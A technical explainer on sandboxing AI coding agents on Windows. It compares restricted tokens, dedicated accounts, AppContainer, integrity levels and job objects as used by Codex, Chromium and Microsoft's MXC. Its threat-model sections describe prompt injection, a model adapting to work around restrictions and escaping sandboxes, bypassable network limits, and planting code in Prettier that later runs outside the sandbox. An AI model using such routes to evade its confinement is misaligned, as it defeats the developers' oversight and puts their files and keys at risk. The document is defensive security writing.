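# Restricted tokens and dedicated low-privilege accounts for confining AI agents, compared with containers and virtual machines

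## What an agent inherits when it runs a command

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses commands and software on a computer runs them. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use commands to read a project, edit its files, run its tests and install the libraries it needs. On Windows, such an agent normally has all the rights of the person who started it. If the model chooses a harmful command, on its own or because an outsider manipulated it, the command can do as much damage as that person could.

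Developers on Windows have two main ways to narrow the rights an agent inherits without moving it into a container or virtual machine, the better-known alternatives. A restricted token is a cut-down copy of the record Windows checks whenever a process asks for access to something. A dedicated account is a local user account that has few rights and exists only to run the agent's processes.

The kernel is the core of an operating system and directly controls memory, files and devices. Every other program must request access to these through the kernel, so it is the natural place to block a request. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives its own view of files, processes and network. Those processes still share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let them escape. A virtual machine is a guest computer with its own kernel, and programs inside it make their requests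 to that kernel rather than directly to the host's. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines, divides the physical processor and memory among them, and keeps guest and host apart. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel therefore still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in something the guest and host share, to escape.

### From the model's choice to a running process

Suppose a developer asks Codex to repair a failing test. The model, which runs in the cloud, returns text containing a command such as `python -m pytest`. The model cannot start a process, so the harness, an ordinary program on the developer's laptop, passes the command to the operating system and sends back the results. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes this division of labour and adds that Codex by default runs with a real user's permissions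 and can do everything that user can do.

The harness typically starts the command through a Windows function called CreateProcess. Microsoft's reference page, *CreateProcessA function (processthreadsapi.h)*, states that the new process runs in the security context of the process that called the function. Python therefore has the developer's rights. If the test suite starts Git, Git has them too, and so does any helper that Git starts. Each process gets these rights by default.

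Besides the parent's rights, a child process inherits its environment variables unless the parent supplies a new set, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. The child can also inherit open handles, which are references to files or other objects that the parent has already opened. An inherited handle keeps its original access rights, so the child can write to a file that it could not have opened itself. Sandbox builders therefore have to block handle inheritance separately.

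The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University treats careless inheritance of rights as a coding fault. In its example, a program running with administrator rights starts Notepad. Notepad may inherit those rights, and a user can then open the file manager from Notepad and reach other users' files and the system settings. The institute recommends the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the rights its job requires. That advice is hard to apply to harnesses because they mostly start other programs, and their developers cannot know in advance which ones.

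This inheritance also helps a defender, because if the harness starts a command with reduced rights, the processes that command launches inherit the reduced rights too. OpenAI tells Codex users that Git, package managers and test runners work inside the same boundary as the command that launched them.

### The records that Windows compares

A principal is the identity in whose name a process acts, such as a user account. Microsoft's *Security principals* defines it more broadly, as any entity that the operating system can authenticate. Windows tracks principals by security identifier (SID) rather than by name. A SID is a value that identifies a user, group, login session or other identity. For instance, S-1-5-32-544 identifies the built-in Administrators group on every Windows machine. Microsoft's *Security identifiers* notes that the system never reuses a SID, even after an administrator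 deletes its account, so a new account cannot pick up the permissions of a deleted one.

When a user signs in, Windows creates an access token. According to Microsoft's *access tokens*, it holds the security identifiers (SIDs) of the account, its groups and the login session, a list of privileges and other fields, and every process that runs on the user's behalf carries a copy. One of the other fields is an optional list of "restricting SIDs", which is empty for an ordinary user. If a restricted token has entries in this list, Windows makes a second access check.

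A privilege is a right to perform an operation on the system as a whole, such as loading a device driver or changing the clock. Most privileges start out disabled, and a process has to enable one before using it. Microsoft's *Privileges* distinguishes them from access rights, which apply to one object at a time. The distinction matters for confinement because some privileges override the permissions on individual files. SeBackupPrivilege, Microsoft's typical example, lets a program back up files on a disk, including files whose permissions would otherwise block it.

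The permissions themselves sit on the object. An access control list, or ACL, is a file's list of permissions, and each line of it is an access control entry, or ACE, which allows or denies certain rights to one SID. (Windows also keeps a separate list for auditing, which has no part in the decision.)

### One access check, worked by hand

Take a Python script that the agent has started. It has to read a file of prices in the project and write it back, so it asks Windows for two rights, read and write. The token it inherited contains four SIDs, fewer than a real one would:

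- the developer's account, S-1-5-21-…-1001
- Everyone, S-1-1-0
- Authenticated Users, S-1-5-11
- the login session, S-1-5-5-X-Y

The file's ACL has three entries. The access check specified in Microsoft's *2.5.3.2 Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode* starts with the set of requested rights and goes through the entries in order. It skips any entry whose SID is not in the token and removes from the set each right that a matching entry allows.

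| Entry | Is the SID in the token? | Rights still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deny write to Network (S-1-5-2) | No, skip | read, write |
| 2. Allow read to Authenticated Users | Yes | write |
| 3. Allow read and write to the developer's account | Yes | none |

The Network group contains users who signed in over a network connection. This developer signed in at the keyboard, so does not belong to it. After the third entry, every requested right has been granted, and Windows opens the file. Neither allowing entry had to grant all the requested rights, because rights from several entries add up. Microsoft's *interaction between threads and securable objects* confirms this with a similar case, in which a group may read and one of its members may write.

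Small changes to the list produce the other outcomes described in Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*. Without the third entry, the check reaches the end of the list before write access has been granted, so Windows refuses the request even though no entry denies it. If the third entry stays but the first denies write access to the developer's account, Windows refuses at once and never reads the other two. If that denying entry comes last, the script gets its access, because the check stops once all the requested rights have been granted. For this reason, Windows has a preferred order for entries, which Microsoft's *Order of ACEs in a DACL* describes as a way to ensure that denials take effect.

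In the pseudocode, a file with no ACL is open to everyone, while a file with an empty ACL is closed to everyone except its owner, who keeps certain rights. The owner can normally read and change the ACL, whatever it contains, unless an entry for a special Owner Rights SID removes those rights. So a developer who adds a denying entry to one of their own files has not stopped an agent that runs as that developer, because the agent can rewrite the ACL and try again.

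This check did not depend on which program requested access. The developer's text editor and the agent's script present the same four SIDs, so they get the same result for every file on the disk. Windows can treat them differently only if their tokens differ, and restricted tokens and dedicated accounts are two ways to create that difference.

### Four sources of a harmful command

How strong a boundary must be depends on where the harmful command came from. The mildest source is an honest mistake, such as a command meant to empty a build folder that has the wrong path and deletes a folder of photographs instead. Nothing is trying to get around the boundary, so blocking the usual means of access is generally enough.

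In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file. Models do not reliably distinguish these instructions from their user's, and may act on both. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) lists altering system files, leaking sensitive information and downloading malware as results to prevent. The attacker chooses the goal, but the model still has to issue the commands.

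Hostile code in a downloaded package can run even if it never appears in the model's context. When the agent runs a routine install command, the package manager runs the package's own setup script with the developer's token, and the script does whatever its author wrote.

A model can also work around limits itself, with no outsider involved. If a restriction makes a command fail, the model can try other ways to finish the task. Unlike fixed malware, it can read the error message and adapt. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) briefly notes that research shows language models developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and gives this as a reason for adding small virtual machines to the company's plans.

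An instruction to the model, such as "never touch files outside the project", affects only which commands the model chooses. It probably prevents many mistakes, but it is weak against prompt injection because the planted text arrives in the same input and competes with it. It also has no effect on a setup script once the script is running. Asking a person to approve each command leaves a similar gap, because the person sees the command that starts an installation but not the processes that follow.

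Limits that a process can ignore are not much better, even when they look technical. OpenAI's first Windows design tried to block network access by setting environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address. Wiesen concedes that a malicious agent could easily bypass this, and that many well-meant programs would too, because they ignore those variables or open their own connections.

The kernel performs the access check, using a token that it keeps. An attacker who has completely taken over a process can rewrite its memory and run any code in it, but cannot add a new SID to its token from there. The function for adjusting privileges can only enable or disable privileges the token already has. Whatever code the process runs, its next request to open a file goes through the same check. This protection holds only while the kernel has no flaw that the attacker can exploit. It also does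 little unless the token grants fewer rights than the developer's own, because a check against the developer's full rights would stop almost none of the harm that matters to the developer.

### The policy agents want, and what Windows users had

Coding agents have largely settled on a policy of reading widely, writing only in the workspace (the folder the agent is meant to change), and using no network unless the user allows it. This is the default in Codex. Its built-in workspace profile, described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, also allows writing to the system's temporary directories, since ordinary build tools leave files there. A second profile allows no writing, and a third removes the local restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox is close to the Codex default. It blocks changes outside the working directory and sends network traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that connects only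 to approved domains.

Agents get wide read access because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered over the disk, so they can usually read the developer's login keys too. Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits are therefore only effective together. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send the keys elsewhere, and without file limits it can regain network access by altering something outside the sandbox. The argument seems right, and it implies that each site a user adds to the allowed list deserves some thought, because the agent can send anything it can read to a site that accepts uploads.

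A boundary of this kind also lets an agent do routine work inside it without asking for approval. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox sets the limits, and a separate approval policy sets when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It also warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant prompts stop reading what they approve.

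When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex users on Windows had only two choices. They could approve nearly every command, including reads, which removed much of the benefit of using an agent, or they could turn on Full Access mode, which let Codex run everything without asking. On macOS and Linux, Codex could use existing sandboxing tools (Seatbelt on macOS, seccomp and bubblewrap on Linux), but Windows had no ready-made tool that suited an agent running arbitrary developer tools. With either choice, commands ran under the developer's own token, so once a command started, Windows would block only what it would also block the developer from doing.

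Developers who could leave native Windows could avoid the choice. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, written when Windows support was still experimental, recommended running Codex in a Docker container or in the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine. This did not help developers whose projects depended on Windows tools.

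## How a restricted token adds a second access check

A restricted token lets a harness run commands under the developer's account with only part of the developer's access. The harness passes its own token to the Windows function CreateRestrictedToken, which returns a reduced copy, and starts the command with that copy. This doesn't require an administrator. Starting a process under a different token normally requires a privilege that only system code holds, but Microsoft makes an exception for restricted versions of the caller's own token so that ordinary applications can create restricted processes.

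### Three ways to cut a token down

The function can remove privileges, mark SIDs as deny-only and add restricting SIDs, in any combination.

Removing privileges is the simplest of these, and it stops a process from using SeBackupPrivilege and similar privileges to bypass ACLs. The caller either lists the privileges to remove or sets a flag that removes all but SeChangeNotifyPrivilege, which lets a process open a file without having rights to every folder on the path. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 1*, by an engineer who worked on a sandbox for Office files, explains that a huge number of Windows functions break without this privilege. He prefers the flag because new versions of Windows add privileges that an older list would not remove.

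When a SID is marked deny-only, ACL entries that deny access still apply to it, but entries that allow access do not. Windows keeps the SID in the token because deleting it could give the process more access than its user has. Suppose a folder's ACL first denies reading to a group called Contractors and then allows reading to Everyone. A contractor's token contains both SIDs, so Windows reaches the denial and refuses. If a sandbox deleted the Contractors SID from the token, the denial would no longer match, and the next entry would let the process read a folder that its own user cannot.

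If the developer's own SID stays enabled, a process under these two measures can still change the developer's files. It can also open one of the developer's unrestricted processes and use its rights. The Office engineer calls the result a speed bump and regards restricting SIDs as the only way to take the user out of the access decision. That seems slightly too strong, because Microsoft's *CreateRestrictedToken function (securitybaseapi.h)* says the user's SID can be marked deny-only as well. But the process would then lose access to the workspace along with everything else, which makes this option little use for an agent.

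Restricting SIDs form a second list in the token. When the list has entries, Windows checks each access request once against the ordinary SIDs and once against the restricting SIDs, and grants it only if both checks succeed. The second list can contain existing groups or synthetic SIDs. Synthetic SIDs belong to no real user and affect access only where an ACL names them. A confined process cannot escape by creating a new token with additional restricting SIDs, because Windows keeps only the SIDs that appear on both the old and new lists.

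A process with a restricted token cannot use a SID unless it is on the second list, but some Microsoft documents call the entries on that list "restricted SIDs". In a comment under Microsoft's *On the confusing names for the Windows service SID types* (2023), a reader named Harry Johnston observes that this sounds as if the process could not use those SIDs. Microsoft also notes that the Windows function for testing whether a token is restricted looks only for restricting SIDs, so it returns "false" for a token that has none, even if the token has lost all its privileges and most of its groups.

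CreateRestrictedToken also accepts four flags:

| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| DISABLE_MAX_PRIVILEGE | Removes every privilege except SeChangeNotifyPrivilege |
| LUA_TOKEN | Disables privileges and SIDs that amount to administrator rights |
| WRITE_RESTRICTED | Applies the second check only to write access |
| SANDBOX_INERT | Exempts the process from AppLocker and Software Restriction Policies, which limit the programs a user may run |

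Despite its name, the SANDBOX_INERT flag loosens control. Windows silently ignores it unless the caller has system-level privileges, according to NtDoc, an online reference to Windows' internal functions.

### The rule as a formula

Let G(S) stand for the rights that an object's ACL grants to a set of SIDs, S. Let E be the token's ordinary SIDs, with the deny-only ones counting only against the process, and let R be its restricting SIDs. The most that a restricted process can get is then

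granted rights = G(E) ∩ G(R)

where ∩ means the rights that appear in both sets. Windows reads the same ACL twice, each time in the way described in the previous section. A request succeeds only if every right it asks for is in the intersection. Because an intersection is never larger than either of its parts, a restricting SID cannot give the process anything that the user lacks.

In an example from *Improving the Granularity of Access Control in Windows NT*, by Swift, Brundrett and colleagues, Jane runs a downloaded stock ticker with one restricting SID, StockTicker, and with one of her groups, SecurityGroup, marked deny-only. One file grants Jane read, write and delete access and grants StockTicker read access, so the program can only read it. A second file grants access only to Jane, so the program cannot access it. A third grants read and write access to both SecurityGroup and StockTicker.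 The program cannot access that file either, because the deny-only group cannot satisfy the first check and StockTicker's entry counts only toward the second.

A write-restricted token relaxes the rule for everything except writing. If N is the set of rights that do not involve writing, then

granted rights = G(E) ∩ (G(R) ∪ N)

where ∪ joins two sets. Reading a file or running a program depends on E alone, as it would for an ordinary token, while writing still needs both lists. NtDoc is more exact about what counts as writing. Windows applies the second check only to parts of GENERIC_WRITE, a standard bundle of rights that has a particular meaning for each type of object.

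### Three tokens and three files

This example uses the developer's token from the earlier example, with the built-in Users group added because a real token would also contain it. The harness makes two restricted copies. Both keep all the ordinary SIDs and have a single synthetic SID, here called Sandbox, on the second list. One copy is fully restricted and the other has the WRITE_RESTRICTED flag. A process under each token tries to read and write three files. "Read" includes loading a file as program code.

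| File and the rights in its ACL | Ordinary token | Fully restricted token | Write-restricted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list in the workspace (developer: read, write; Sandbox: read, write) | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| Photograph outside it (developer: read, write) | read, write | nothing | read |
| Windows library (Users: read) | read | nothing | read |

For the photograph, G(E) contains read and write but G(R) is empty, because no entry names Sandbox. The intersection is empty, so the fully restricted process cannot open the file. Under the write-restricted token, Windows makes the second check only when the process tries to write, so reading succeeds and writing fails. This file policy suits coding agents, and the harness had to add Sandbox only to the workspace's ACLs.

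The last row explains why a fully restricted process often fails at startup. Before a Python script can run, the Windows loader, which prepares a program to start, must open Python's own files and the system libraries they need. The process cannot read those libraries, so it never starts. The developer cannot easily fix this by naming Sandbox in every ACL, because an ordinary user has no right to change the ACLs of system files. There is also no dependable list of what to change. According to Chromium's *Sandbox*, which documents the sandbox in the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, the loader opens many resources that Microsoft has not documented and may change at any time.

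Putting a large group such as Users on the second list solves part of the problem, because G(R) for the library then contains read and the library loads. The Office engineer's sandbox used Everyone, Users, the login session and a built-in SID called Restricted. He found by experiment that nothing worked without Restricted, which was missing from the documentation. Adobe used the same four for Adobe Reader, according to Computer Weekly's *Sandboxing for secure app development*. These programs could use the installed libraries but not the user's private documents, whose permissions normally grant nothing to such broad groups. However, the sandboxed program can also write to every folder where Users or Everyone may write.

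Even then, the Office engineer's first processes failed at startup with an undocumented error. A process is an object with an ACL, which Windows copies from a template in the token. The template did not grant access to any SID on the second list, so the process could not access itself. He fixed this by writing a new template that gave full control to the system, administrators and the login session, whose SID was on both lists.

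Write-restricted tokens avoid most of the loading trouble, and Microsoft has used them for Windows itself. Microsoft's *Write-restricted token* describes the Windows Firewall service in Windows Vista, which runs under an account that several services share. The second list in the service's token contains SIDs for this one service, the login session, Everyone and write-restricted services in general. Microsoft's engineers gave the service's SID full control of the firewall log folder and of the part of the registry, Windows' settings database, that holds the firewall rules. An attacker who took over the service could write there and wherever Everyone could, but almost nowhere else. The engineers acknowledge that the approach takes a lot of work, because someone has to find every write that a program needs and grant it explicitly. They present this kind of token as new in Vista, although the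 function's reference page lists a value for the flag in Windows XP with Service Pack 2.

### A Windows 2000 design that lost some of its parts

In Windows NT 4.0, the only way to give a process fewer rights than its user was to disable privileges. By the late 1990s this was a practical problem, because a fault in a web browser or mail program could expose all of a user's files to an attacker, and small programs downloaded from web pages ran with the user's full rights. Swift and colleagues at Microsoft presented restricted tokens as a solution at a conference on access control in May 2001. *Security model using restricted tokens* (Chan, Garg and colleagues, 2001), the patent on the idea, lists several of the same people as inventors.

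The designers wanted untrusted code to have no more access than its user, and users to be able to limit a program to particular objects, without a separate security model. Research systems such as Janus and Tron had instead intercepted a program's requests to the operating system and inspected the details. Windows 2000 had more than two hundred kinds of request, and in *Improving the Granularity of Access Control for Windows 2000*, the longer journal version of the paper, Swift, Brundrett and colleagues argue that trapping and verifying each one would be difficult. They preferred to reuse the ACLs that already protected the system's objects, partly because administrators would have only one mechanism to learn. They concede that interception is more flexible, because it reveals everything about a request and not just the access rights requested.

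In the journal version, Swift and colleagues describe two ways to choose restricting SIDs. Each program can have its own SID, which gives tight control but requires someone to identify every object the program needs. Or each SID can stand for a class of resources, such as scratch space or the user interface, and a program receives one SID for each class it may use. The team built such classes for the network and on-screen windows, but dropped them from Windows 2000 because of schedule pressure. The release also lacked both a trusted service to open network connections for confined programs and a policy for choosing a downloaded program's restrictions according to the website it came from. Windows 2000 included the enforcement mechanism and a single general SID for restricted processes, but nothing to determine who should use it or how.

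Few programs used it at first. Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens*, part of the Windows 2000 documentation, suggests web pages and mail attachments as natural uses, but adds that neither Internet Explorer 5 nor Outlook 2000 used them. Swift and colleagues acknowledged that they had little practical experience with the mechanism. The Office engineer describes SAFER, the larger Microsoft effort that included restricted tokens, as a "somewhat failed" attempt at sandboxing. He attributed this partly to SAFER's attempt to confine general-purpose programs on the same desktop as everything else, and concluded that a serious boundary needs a program written with the sandbox in mind. His own case was a converter for Office files, whose sandbox was the subject of *Practical Sandboxing*, a 2007 talk at the Black Hat security conference.

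### Chromium's renderer and its broker

Chromium took that advice furthest. Its renderer, the process that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, routinely handles hostile input. Chromium's developers assume that an attacker controls it almost from the start. In the strictest token, every ordinary SID except the login session's is deny-only, so it can't match an entry that allows access. The second list contains only S-1-0-0, the null SID, which stands for a group with no members. The token has no privileges, not even the one that DISABLE_MAX_PRIVILEGE leaves.

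Almost no ACL grants anything to the null SID, so G(R) is empty for nearly every object on the machine. Chromium's developers consider it "near impossible" to find an existing resource that Windows would open for such a token. A file with no ACL is normally open to everyone, but the renderer lacks SeChangeNotifyPrivilege, so it also needs rights to the folders above the file. An ACL on the disk's top folder is therefore enough to keep the renderer out.

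A process with no access needs a helper. In Chromium this is the broker, the main browser process, which runs with the user's normal rights. It opens most of what the renderer needs and passes over the handles, which keep their access rights regardless of the renderer's token. For other needs, the sandbox library inside the renderer can forward a request to the broker, which checks it against a list of rules and carries it out or refuses. A rule might allow reading files in one log folder if their names match a pattern. This forwarding is there for compatibility. The token provides the security, because if hostile code skips the forwarding and calls Windows directly, Windows checks the renderer's own token and refuses.

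Chromium solves the loading problem with two tokens. The process has the strict token from the beginning, but its first thread (a sequence of instructions that the process runs) temporarily uses a token close to an ordinary user's. The loader and the standard libraries run on that thread. The renderer then calls LowerToken, which permanently discards the more privileged token. It has to do this before any untrusted input arrives, and it has to close any sensitive handles first, because a handle left open would remain usable.

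### Why the same token does not suit a shell

A renderer can run under these restrictions because its developers know what it needs. They wrote its code, linked the sandbox library into it and chose when to call LowerToken. The renderer also doesn't need to start other programs, and Chromium doesn't allow it to.

An agent's shell, by contrast, runs programs such as Git and Python, which don't call LowerToken. Git reads settings from the user's profile and starts helpers, and Python searches several folders for whatever a script imports. Both rely on being able to open files by name. If the harness gave Git a stronger token for startup, Git would keep it, and without that token, Git would probably fail to load. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, another Windows sandbox, for a similar reason. AppContainer suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but Codex has to run whatever tools the agent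 decides it needs.

A broker can work with programs that weren't written to use one. Sandboxie, which runs ordinary Windows programs in isolation, starts them with a token so weak that they "would crash right away", according to Sandboxie-Plus' *Isolation Mechanism*. It then redirects many of their system requests through its own driver, which applies the sandbox's rules. This brings back the interception that the designers of Windows 2000 wanted to avoid and adds code to the kernel.

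Swift and colleagues also left open how to treat a process that runs code from several sources. If the process receives only the rights that all the sources share, it may not be able to work, but if it receives every right that any source has, the least trusted code gets too many rights. A Python process that imports both the developer's code and a newly downloaded package has this problem.

The write-restricted token avoids much of this problem because the harness doesn't have to predict what programs will read. It needs only a list of places where they may write, which for a coding agent is short and mostly known beforehand. OpenAI chose this kind of token for Codex, with a synthetic SID on the token's second list. The token doesn't restrict what the agent reads, so it still needs to be paired with a network limit.

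### What a list of SIDs cannot express

Restricted tokens do not provide that network limit. Swift and colleagues note that the rights an ACL can grant on a network socket, the object through which a program communicates, do not distinguish one destination from another, so no entry can allow connections to a package library and refuse all others. The trusted service dropped from Windows 2000 would have checked each destination before connecting. Windows Firewall cannot provide the limit for a restricted token on the user's own account either. Wiesen found that a firewall rule cannot match a SID on the second list, so OpenAI had no way to block only the processes that carried Codex's synthetic SID.

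A restricted token also doesn't protect objects that lack useful ACLs. USB sticks often use FAT32, a disk format that stores no permissions, and a process under even Chromium's strictest token can read and write such a disk if it can guess the path. Some blocks of memory shared between processes have the same weakness. The token also doesn't restrict window messages, which programs use to notify each other of events such as key presses, between windows on the same desktop. Microsoft therefore warns developers to run restricted programs on a separate desktop. Chromium creates an invisible one and adds job objects and integrity levels, two other Windows limits, for actions that ACLs do not cover.

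Both access checks are only as sound as the kernel that makes them, and any kind of request that a confined process can still send to the kernel may expose a flaw. Forshaw (2014), a security researcher at Google, called kernel security extremely important to sandboxes like Chrome's. Forshaw (2020) later found that Microsoft had changed one line of the Windows 10 kernel and broken a check that restricted-token sandboxes relied on, which weakened Chromium's sandbox even though its developers had changed nothing.

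Finally, a restricted token limits a process but not how the files it writes are used later. Swift and colleagues give the example of a hostile mail program that saves a file while restricted. When the user later opens that file from an ordinary program, it can do damage with the user's full rights, because Windows does not record that it came from a confined process. A coding agent's job is to produce files that the user will later open or run. If it writes a harmful test script into the workspace, both access checks allow the write, and the script runs under the developer's ordinary token when the developer starts the tests by hand.

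## AppContainer, integrity levels and job objects

A restricted token decides which objects a process may open, but it does little about the network, the clipboard or messages between windows. Windows has other mechanisms that cover some of these gaps. Sandbox builders often combine them with restricted tokens, and the mechanisms are easy to confuse because several of them also attach a SID or a label to the process. They answer different questions:

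| Mechanism | Question it answers | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted token | Which objects may the process open? | The object's ACL, checked against two lists of SIDs |
| AppContainer | Which objects and which kinds of network access does this sandbox have? | ACLs and network rules, checked against SIDs that belong to the sandbox |
| Integrity level | Does the process rank high enough to write to the object? | A rank on the process and a rank on the object |
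| Job object | How much may a group of processes use, and which interface functions may it call? | Limits attached to the group |
| Private desktop | Which windows can the process reach? | The desktop on which the process runs |

### Integrity levels and the relabelled workspace

An integrity level is a rank, such as low, medium or high, that Windows gives to processes and objects. Programs normally run at medium when the developer starts them, and Windows treats an unlabelled file as medium too. Under the no-write-up rule, a process can't write to an object that ranks above it, even if the object's ACL allows the write. By default, the rule doesn't restrict reading files. Windows also checks the ACL, so a high rank doesn't grant access by itself.

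Wiesen considered this mechanism before OpenAI built its own sandbox. Codex would have relabelled the workspace as low integrity and run its commands at that level. Windows would then have let the commands write to the workspace but blocked writes to the developer's other files. For the price list, the photograph and the Windows library in the earlier example, a low-integrity process would get the same results as one with a write-restricted token. The design also would not have needed an administrator.

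OpenAI rejected it because the new label would let low-integrity processes in general, not only Codex, write to the workspace. Wiesen considered this much riskier than ACL entries that name a single sandbox.

The reason is valid, but the exposure is narrower than it sounds because Windows would still check the ACL. A Chromium renderer's token matches almost no allowing entry, so the renderer couldn't write to the workspace whatever the workspace's label. The danger comes from processes that run at low integrity but otherwise carry the developer's ordinary token. Suppose a malicious document takes over a document viewer that confines itself this way. The attacker could already read the developer's source code. Relabelling the workspace would let the attacker change it too, and the developer would later run the altered code at medium integrity.

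OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example of how such a change might go unnoticed. If the agent adds malicious code to a project's installed copy of Prettier, a code formatter, Git may not list the change, because developers often set Git to ignore installed packages. An editor that runs Prettier whenever the developer saves a file would then execute the code outside the sandbox. Any other process that can write to the folder could make the same change.

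OpenAI couldn't have fixed this by choosing a different label, because Windows has only a handful of integrity levels and none of them can identify a particular sandbox. Two agents at low integrity, each with its own relabelled project, could write to each other's files. A harness can prevent this by giving each agent a different synthetic SID.

Integrity levels are more useful when added to a restricted token, as Chromium does. The no-write-up rule covers processes as well as files, so a low-integrity process can't tamper with the memory of the developer's editor. This blocks one way around a weakly restricted token and doesn't require relabeling the workspace.

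### Job objects and private desktops

A job object is a group of processes that Windows manages as a unit. When a process in the job starts another, the new process joins the job unless the job's settings let it leave. A harness can cap the job's memory, processor time and number of processes, and it can end every process in the job at once. For an agent, ending them all at once is probably the most useful of these. If a test run leaves a web server and two helper processes running, ending the job stops all three, whereas ending only the first process could leave the others running.

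A job can also block user-interface functions that file permissions don't cover, such as reading the clipboard. If the developer copies a password from a password manager, other programs in the same login session can normally read it, including a process with a write-restricted token.

Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examines how Microsoft uses these limits for agents. Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, is software that runs an agent's commands under one policy format and enforces the policy through several isolation mechanisms. For its process sandbox on Windows, MXC translates the policy's interface settings into job limits. These can stop the group from:

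- reading or writing the clipboard
- using windows that belong to processes outside the job
- changing display or system settings
- switching desktops or logging the user off
- injecting input or changing the input method

The last two limits are newer than the rest. MXC omits them on versions of Windows that would reject them, so the same policy gives slightly less protection on those versions.

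MXC creates the process suspended, puts it in the job and only then lets it run. If the process ran first, it could start a child before joining the job, and the child would escape the job's limits. MXC also gives the process a fresh set of environment variables, so it doesn't inherit access keys from the harness's variables.

For commands that need no windows, MXC can also block calls to win32k.sys, the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics. This stops an attacker from exploiting flaws in a large amount of kernel code, which a restricted token can't do. But none of these measures protects files. A process in a very strict job can still delete the developer's photographs if it has the developer's ordinary token.

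Private desktops isolate windows more directly. A desktop is a kernel object that holds a set of windows, and window messages don't cross between desktops. If a harness starts the agent's commands on an invisible desktop, as Chromium does with its renderer, the commands can't press buttons in the developer's windows or use a message hook to record what the developer types in them.

The clipboard belongs to the window station, which can contain several desktops. A private desktop therefore leaves the clipboard shared, and the sandbox still needs the job limits. If a build tool opens an error message on an invisible desktop and waits for a click, the developer never sees the message and the command appears to hang. MXC's session containers separate more than a private desktop does, because they give the agent its own account and login session.

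### How AppContainer decides a request

AppContainer is a Windows sandbox in which a process starts with almost no access. Microsoft introduced it with Windows 8, mainly for apps from its store. As with a fully restricted token, the process keeps the developer's identity, but Windows allows access only if the ACL grants it to both the developer and one of the sandbox's SIDs.

The most specific of these is the package SID, which Windows derives from the sandbox's name. The same name always produces the same SID, so a harness can grant a sandbox permissions and reuse them in later runs. Capabilities are also SIDs, and each stands for a class of access. The internetClient capability, for example, allows outgoing internet connections.

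According to Holmwood, MXC first registers a name with Windows and receives the package SID. It then collects the capabilities that the policy lists, adds one of its own called AgenticAppContainer, and adds internetClient if the policy allows network access by this route. Finally, it attaches the package SID and the capabilities to its CreateProcess call, and Windows starts the command inside the AppContainer.

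An ordinary AppContainer process also belongs to the group ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES. Windows grants this group read access to its own program folders, so system libraries load and AppContainer avoids many of the startup problems of a fully restricted token. A process in the less-privileged variant (LPAC) belongs instead to the narrower group ALL RESTRICTED APPLICATION PACKAGES, and can open only what an ACL grants to that group, to the package SID or to one of the process's capabilities. MXC offers this variant as a setting.

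The files are the same as before, plus a copy of Python that the developer installed in their own profile, the folder where Windows keeps a user's documents and settings. The workspace's ACL has an entry for the sandbox's SID, which is the synthetic SID for the write-restricted token and the package SID for the AppContainer.

| File and the rights in its ACL | Write-restricted token | AppContainer |
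|---|---|---|
| Price list in the workspace (developer: read, write; sandbox's SID: read, write) | read, write | read, write |
| Photograph outside it (developer: read, write) | read | nothing |
| Windows library (Users: read; ALL APPLICATION PACKAGES: read) | read | read |
| Python in the developer's profile (developer: read, write) | read | nothing |

A process running in an AppContainer can't read a user's photograph or a file of login keys. It also can't load Python until someone adds the package SID to the ACL of Python's folder.

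Its network controls are also better than those of a restricted token on the developer's own account, because a Windows Firewall rule can match a package SID. Holmwood found that MXC ties its rules for allowed and blocked hosts to the package SID, so they affect one sandbox and leave the developer's browser alone. (In its notes for the preview, Microsoft listed host filtering as not yet supported on Windows, so this code may not have been ready for use.)

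Adding firewall rules generally requires administrator rights, but a harness can block internet access without them by running the agent in an AppContainer that lacks the internetClient capability. OpenAI's first Windows design relied on environment variables and had no such block.

### OpenAI's case against AppContainer

Wiesen recognised AppContainer as a real operating-system boundary, but rejected it because nobody knows in advance what Codex will need to run. Taken literally, that reason is too broad, because a harness can start any program in an AppContainer without listing it beforehand. What must be specified is which objects those programs can open. A harness can easily list the few places where the agent may write, but not everything that Git, Python and package managers read. OpenAI expects that limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary workflows.

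A harness could grant the package SID read access to the whole profile. Most tools would then find their files, but the agent could also read the developer's keys, and AppContainer would lose its main advantage over a write-restricted token. Windows also makes the same additional check for registry keys and some of the channels programs use to communicate, so a tool that can read every file it needs may still fail.

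OpenAI's later work weakens the objection somewhat. Its elevated sandbox runs commands under separate accounts, which can't read the developer's profile by default, so OpenAI still had to guess what tools would read. It gave the accounts read access to a list of common folders, which Wiesen calls "best-effort". The guess is easier for a separate account than for an AppContainer process, because the account can already read whatever Windows lets all signed-in users read, while the process starts with less access. The objection is therefore mostly about how much access a harness has to grant and how often it will grant too little.

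### MXC's process container and its three tiers

Microsoft, by contrast, relies on AppContainer for its process container, which is MXC's default on Windows. In June 2026 it recommended the process container for coding agents in particular, because it is fast enough for a developer's constant editing and testing. ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that the October release still used mechanisms based on AppContainer.

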